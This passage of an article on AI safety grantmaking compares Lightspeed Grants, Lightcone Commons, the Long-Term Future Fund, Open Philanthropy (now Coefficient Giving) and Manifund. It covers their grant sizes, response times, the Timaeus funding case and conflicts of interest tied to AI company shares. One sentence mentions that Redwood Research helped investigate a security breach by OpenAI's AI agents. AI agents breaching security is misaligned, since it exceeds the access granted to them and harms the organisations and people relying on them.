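This time Tallinn offered $10 million on the condition that others supplied another $10 million. Their tentative contributions included about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had declined to pay for Lightspeed's operations; at least $5 million from two anonymous donors; and about $2 million each from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and the LTFF, which closed the following month. Including two smaller donors, the others would contribute about $14 million. If they all paid, Tallinn would supply roughly two-fifths of the money, compared with nearly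 all of it in 2023.

The platform also charges funders 5 percent on top of their grants, with discounts for the largest. Lightcone gets 3 percent and the evaluators get 2 percent. On a $20 million round, Lightcone would collect up to $600,000, more than Habryka had said he needed for a year of Lightspeed.

| | Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | Lightcone Commons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One | Every three months |
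| Expected size at launch | $5M | $15M to $25M |
| Pay for evaluators | $20,000 each | 2% of the money they direct |
| Shared grants | Evaluators split the cost equally | Funders and evaluators split it in proportion to their budgets |
| Fast grants | By SFF's speculation grantors | By people whom each funder chooses |
| Promised decision | Within 60 days | About two months after the first deadline |

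The new way of splitting costs changes what each funder pays when their budgets are unequal. Suppose one funder is giving away $300,000 and another $100,000, and both want a project to have $100,000. Under an equal split, each would pay $50,000, half of the smaller funder's budget. Under the new split, they pay $75,000 and $25,000, a quarter of each budget. If the larger funder wants the project to have $150,000, that funder pays the last $50,000 alone.

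Evaluators can now specialise, skip applications outside their field, use AI tools to help with reading, and recommend projects that never applied. Their pay now depends on how much money funders entrust to them. If funders had entrusted Lightspeed's $9.6 million to five evaluators in equal shares under these terms, each would have earned about $38,000. This rewards people whose judgement funders trust, but it could also tempt evaluators to recommend what funders already like.

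Funders can still withdraw after reading the evaluations, as they could in 2023. But once they lock in their amounts, they have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from future rounds. This gives applicants some protection that Lightspeed's rules did not.

Ordinary decisions are no faster than Lightspeed's. One commenter calculated that with quarterly rounds and a two-month wait, applicants could wait up to five months. Habryka answered that the early deadline applied only to the first round, that later waits would average about two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. Urgent projects would again depend on individuals who can approve grants alone. If such a person pays a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 of the round's money goes back into that person's budget.

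Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, called the platform an "urgently needed and excellent idea" that would complement SFF. He was one of its first evaluators, so he was not a disinterested observer. Funders have since settled the first round's grants, and Lightcone has reported on them in *The commons without the tragedy*. Some rounds may not have a complete public list, because Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lets funders and evaluators decide what they disclose.

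As in 2023, sceptics cannot block a grant. Habryka intended this, so that people who disagree about a great deal can still jointly fund what they agree on, but the risk of harmful grants remains. In November, *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026) suggested that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022". Young asked which Future Fund grants had done the most harm and what Lightcone Commons could do to make things go better this time.

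## How did Lightspeed Grants compare with the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and Manifund?

In mid-2023, someone with a small AI safety project could apply to Lightspeed or the LTFF, try to interest Open Philanthropy, or post a proposal on Manifund, a new charity that made its grants publicly on its website.

| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | LTFF | Open Philanthropy | Manifund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
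| Who decided | About five evaluators and the funders | Part-time fund managers | Its own staff | 16 regrantors, each acting alone |
| Whose money | Almost all Tallinn's | Many donors, plus Open Philanthropy | Moskovitz and Tuna | An anonymous donor and SFF |
| Average grant | $101,300 (median $54,900) | About $37,000 | Perhaps $370,000 to $740,000 | About $37,000 |
| Promised response | 30 to 60 days, or 14 for a venture grant | Eight weeks | No overall figure | Under two weeks from first conversation |
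| Actual response | Five to six weeks after the deadline for the main round | Median of 29 days | No overall figure | No overall figure |
| Who could apply | Anyone, for one month | Anyone, at any time | Varied, with no open call for technical safety research | Anyone, by posting a proposal |
| What it published | Recipients and amounts, but few purposes | Most grants, some with reasons | Most grants, after a delay | Every grant, with reasons |

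The range for Open Philanthropy is rough. It comes from a guess by Linchuan Zhang, the LTFF manager who posts as Linch, that Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff made about as many grants as the LTFF, but 10 to 20 times as large.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

Habryka started Lightspeed partly because funders could take months to reply. He was a manager at one of those funders, the LTFF, but its typical applicant got an answer sooner than Lightspeed promised. The LTFF's report on its grants since January 2022, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives a median response time of 29 days and a total of 327 grants worth $12.16 million.

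The complaint makes more sense if it was about the slow cases. Zhang put the Long-Term Future Fund's average response time at about two months, twice the median, so some people must have waited much longer. One applicant commented on the fund's report that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over the next four months and heard nothing. A commenter with a lot of nonprofit fundraising experience thought two months was still faster than about 80 percent of foundations. But foundations mostly fund organisations, which can usually survive a late reply better than a researcher without a salary.

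Habryka had less reason to complain about the LTFF's choice of projects. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* listed seven past grants as examples of what the round was meant to fund, and the LTFF made at least four of them during the period its report covers.

Part of the delay came from a shortage of staff. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and Habryka estimated that the managers together worked the equivalent of about one and a half full-time jobs. The LTFF was also short of money. At the end of 2022 it had raised its bar to a level that 28 percent of its earlier grants that year would not have met. On 3 July 2023 it had $992,870 in reserve, about one month's spending. It put roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that met the new bar on hold while it looked for donations, and at least one applicant didn't know about this. Zhang said the holds, and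 attempts to pass projects to other funders, made the waits longer.

Lightspeed's grant to the LTFF was enough to cover about six days of the fund's spending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $564,000, enough for 17 more days.

Open Philanthropy was a much bigger supporter, supplying about 45 percent of the LTFF's money in 2022. The LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked there. After the Future Fund closed, both organisations wanted the LTFF to be more clearly independent, partly so that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds announced that Bergal would step down, and Open Philanthropy's two-to-one match was part of the same change. Donors had reached the match's $3.5 million limit by 21 December 2023. Tallinn's gifts presumably didn't count towards it, since the terms excluded anyone who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the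 field. The match made the LTFF's income depend on what other donors thought of it, but two of every three matched dollars still came from Open Philanthropy.

The LTFF closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the head of EA Funds, Caleb Parikh, wrote that other funders now made many of the kinds of grants the LTFF had specialised in, and that its managers had other valuable things to do. He also found that the grants he most wanted to make, such as grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, often created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons. The other $900,000 or so went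 to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The new fund also accepts applications at any time and usually gives less than $150,000, but it has a full-time head and concentrates on AI. EA Funds declined to promise a response time until the fund could reliably meet one, which is probably wise given how the LTFF's eight-week promise turned out.

### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy had much more money than the other three funders, but too few staff to distribute it. Bergal wrote in September 2023 that it was not taking open applications for technical AI safety research, although it still funded individuals and groups it found in other ways. A researcher with a good idea and no contacts could apply to the LTFF at any time, or to Lightspeed for a month, but had no obvious way to reach Open Philanthropy. Bergal estimated that only about 10 percent of the LTFF's stronger applicants had also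 applied to one of Open Philanthropy's programmes.

Staff-led grantmaking requires specialists on staff, but they can get to know a research group, give it several years of funding and help it plan. Lightspeed's evaluators had to compare about 600 requests in a few weeks, and with no second round they could not give successful projects more money.

In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount by October 2023. Cotra thought that with more staff this could "pretty readily double or more". The FTX collapse had made the staff shortage worse. Soon after starting to make grants in late 2022, Cotra had to work full-time until about the end of January on applications from people the Future Fund had left without money.

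Another grantmaker there, Peter Favaloro, later agreed that its technical safety work had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity". But Favaloro added that the team had looked for opportunities it was missing and was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to start. This is hard to reconcile with the LTFF's long list of projects it couldn't afford. Perhaps the two funders had different standards, or Open Philanthropy was looking for larger projects than the $37,000 grants the LTFF typically made.

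The disagreement may help explain why Open Philanthropy didn't support Lightspeed and why it gave Lightcone an exit grant for its work beyond LessWrong. Lightspeed's five evaluators could have assessed more applications cheaply, but this would have appealed to Open Philanthropy only if it thought an open round would attract projects worth funding.

Open Philanthropy has since moved some way towards open applications, with *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Now called Coefficient Giving, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. One $10 million grant, for an institute to bring mathematicians into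 AI safety, was approved 12 days after the first conversation, which would have been fast even for a Lightspeed venture grant. But Coefficient still describes staff time as the main limit on its work, and expects to turn down many good proposals.

### Manifund

Manifund came closest to copying the Future Fund's regranting. In May 2023 it met an anonymous donor who had liked that programme and offered $1.5 million for a similar one. Manifund was keen, partly because FTX's collapse had slowed grants across the field, including its own. Its founders also had experience of regranting, because an offer from a Future Fund regrantor had started the first investment round of Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company from which Manifund grew. Manifold for Charity, Manifund's legal parent, also had $500,000 of FTX money but planned to keep it out of the new grants.

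The programme opened in July with 14 regrantors. Manifund later approved four more, while some of the original 14 withdrew or were inactive. A regrantor who likes a project writes a public explanation, and Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its mission before paying. Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. Unlike at Lightspeed, nobody has to wait for a round to close or for other evaluators to finish.

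Anyone can read the applications on Manifund, the regrantors' reasons and the discussion between them, which is much more than Lightspeed published. This openness helped some projects find other money. For example, someone contacted MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers, about funding it after seeing its page. Because applications are public, Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere.

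Relying on individuals also caused problems. One commenter objected that Manifund had given a $50,000 budget to Rachel Weinberg, who built its website and was married to its co-founder, Austin Chen. Chen replied that they both needed to make grants to build a good product for other regrantors, and invited people to judge her grants. Most of the five regrantors with the largest budgets, up to about $400,000 each, were too busy to look for many projects. Much of their money was still unspent in the last weeks of the year, when they recommended more grants than it could cover, so Manifund had to reject two it would otherwise have approved. Lightspeed's evaluators had to finish by fixed deadlines, although these slowed some applicants down.

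Manifund made 54 grants worth $2.01 million in 2023, about a fifth of Lightspeed's total. It failed to get more money from Lightspeed for regranting. An application to Open Philanthropy for $5 million, posted on the website of Manifund regrantor Sempere (2023), also failed. Manifund lent Lightcone $300,000 when Lightcone was short of cash.

Manifund is still regranting on much the same scale. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and it wants to raise between $2 million and $5 million for the next programme (Manifund, 2026). It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good projects that others have missed. This is plausible for the first few grants, but it also suggests keeping each regrantor's budget small.

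### Timaeus

Timaeus shows how these funders could support the same project at different times. It began as a plan for six months of research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. The founders wanted to know how structure forms in a neural network during training and whether it forms in sudden steps. When they posted their proposal on Manifund, they had no other funding but had already applied to Lightspeed and SFF.

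Evan Hubinger, a regrantor who worked at the AI company Anthropic, gave Timaeus $100,000. He had mentored one of its founders, Jesse Hoogland. Three other regrantors brought the total to $143,000 in August 2023. Lightspeed gave Timaeus nothing in its first tranche and $29,400 in its second, while SFF recommended $426,000.

These grants were less independent than they look, because Tallinn paid for both the Lightspeed grant and the SFF one. Some of the Manifund money was probably his too, because Manifund had funded its smaller regrantors mainly from an SFF grant. Hubinger's $100,000 was the only large contribution that clearly came from someone else.

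Timaeus later received $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving, and in June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation with a $160 million Coefficient grant. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early donors as if they had bought shares:

1. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
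2. It divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, for a return of about 53 times.
3. It multiplies Manifund's $143,000 by 53 to get $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total.

The result depends heavily on counting the full $160 million grant. Only $108 million is certain, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Using $108 million instead gives Manifund's stake a value of about $5.15 million, slightly less than its regranting budget. The calculation also measures how much money an organisation attracted, not how much good it did, and Manifund chose one of its most successful grants as its example.

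This method also can't show the value of giving early in 2023, because it treats all of that year's donations as a single round. Lightspeed's late $29,400 grew 53 times by the same method, to about $1.6 million. Hoogland's own account that Manifund's money let the group start months earlier is better evidence for the value of speed. Manifund (2025) adds that public comments by two regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. Timaeus might well have got SFF's money anyway, in which case Manifund's main contribution was letting it start earlier.

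### Is money still scarce?

Money is much less scarce for large AI safety organisations than it was. Resolution's grant alone is larger than McAleese's estimate of $117 million for the whole field in 2022. But most of Coefficient's money has come from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors had provided more than $200 million in 2025, across all of Coefficient's causes. So donations from the staff and shareholders of AI companies can't explain most of the growth so far, though expected donations from them can explain some of it. Coefficient says it is giving more now partly so that organisations will be ready to use those donations.

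Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that roughly $300 billion in new wealth could go to philanthropy over several years. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported a forecast of $370 billion in new charitable assets if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to nearly $40 billion. That money would be spread across all charitable causes, but even 1 percent of $40 billion would exceed what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith he had "basically no idea" how much would come through his organisation.

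Small projects may not benefit much from the growth in funding for some time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work in AI safety grantmaking, and a grantmaker with hundreds of millions of dollars to distribute has little time for a $25,000 request. The Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million, believes that the field will soon have more money than organisations able to use it, and that new organisations get started through small early grants. If it is right, the kind of grant Lightspeed made in 2023 is still in short supply, even though total funding has grown several times over.

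### Is it FTX again?

Unlike FTX's money, the new money would come from many people at more than one company, so a single arrest or bankruptcy couldn't stop all of it. Shares in a real business are also a much sounder basis for a donation than money taken from an exchange's customers, and grantees would have less reason to fear clawback.

But the donors' wealth would tend to rise and fall together, since the money would come mainly from shares in two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. A charity that hires staff in the expectation of donations from those shares could run short of money after a bad year for AI companies, even without any wrongdoing. Open Philanthropy had a milder version of this problem in 2022, when the fall in Meta's share price contributed to its pause in new commitments.

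Funding from AI company shares also creates a conflict of interest that FTX's money mostly didn't, because AI safety groups investigate and criticise the companies whose shares would pay for their work. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of AI companies. For example, Redwood Research, a safety group with a $36 million Coefficient grant, helped investigate a security breach by OpenAI's AI agents. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and most of its money still comes from elsewhere.

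The conflict of interest is more direct at Manifund, which now wants employees of AI companies to pay for part of their own regranting budgets. These employees know the research well, and Hubinger was one of Manifund's most active regrantors in 2023. But they would be choosing which outside researchers to fund, using money that depends on their employers' success.
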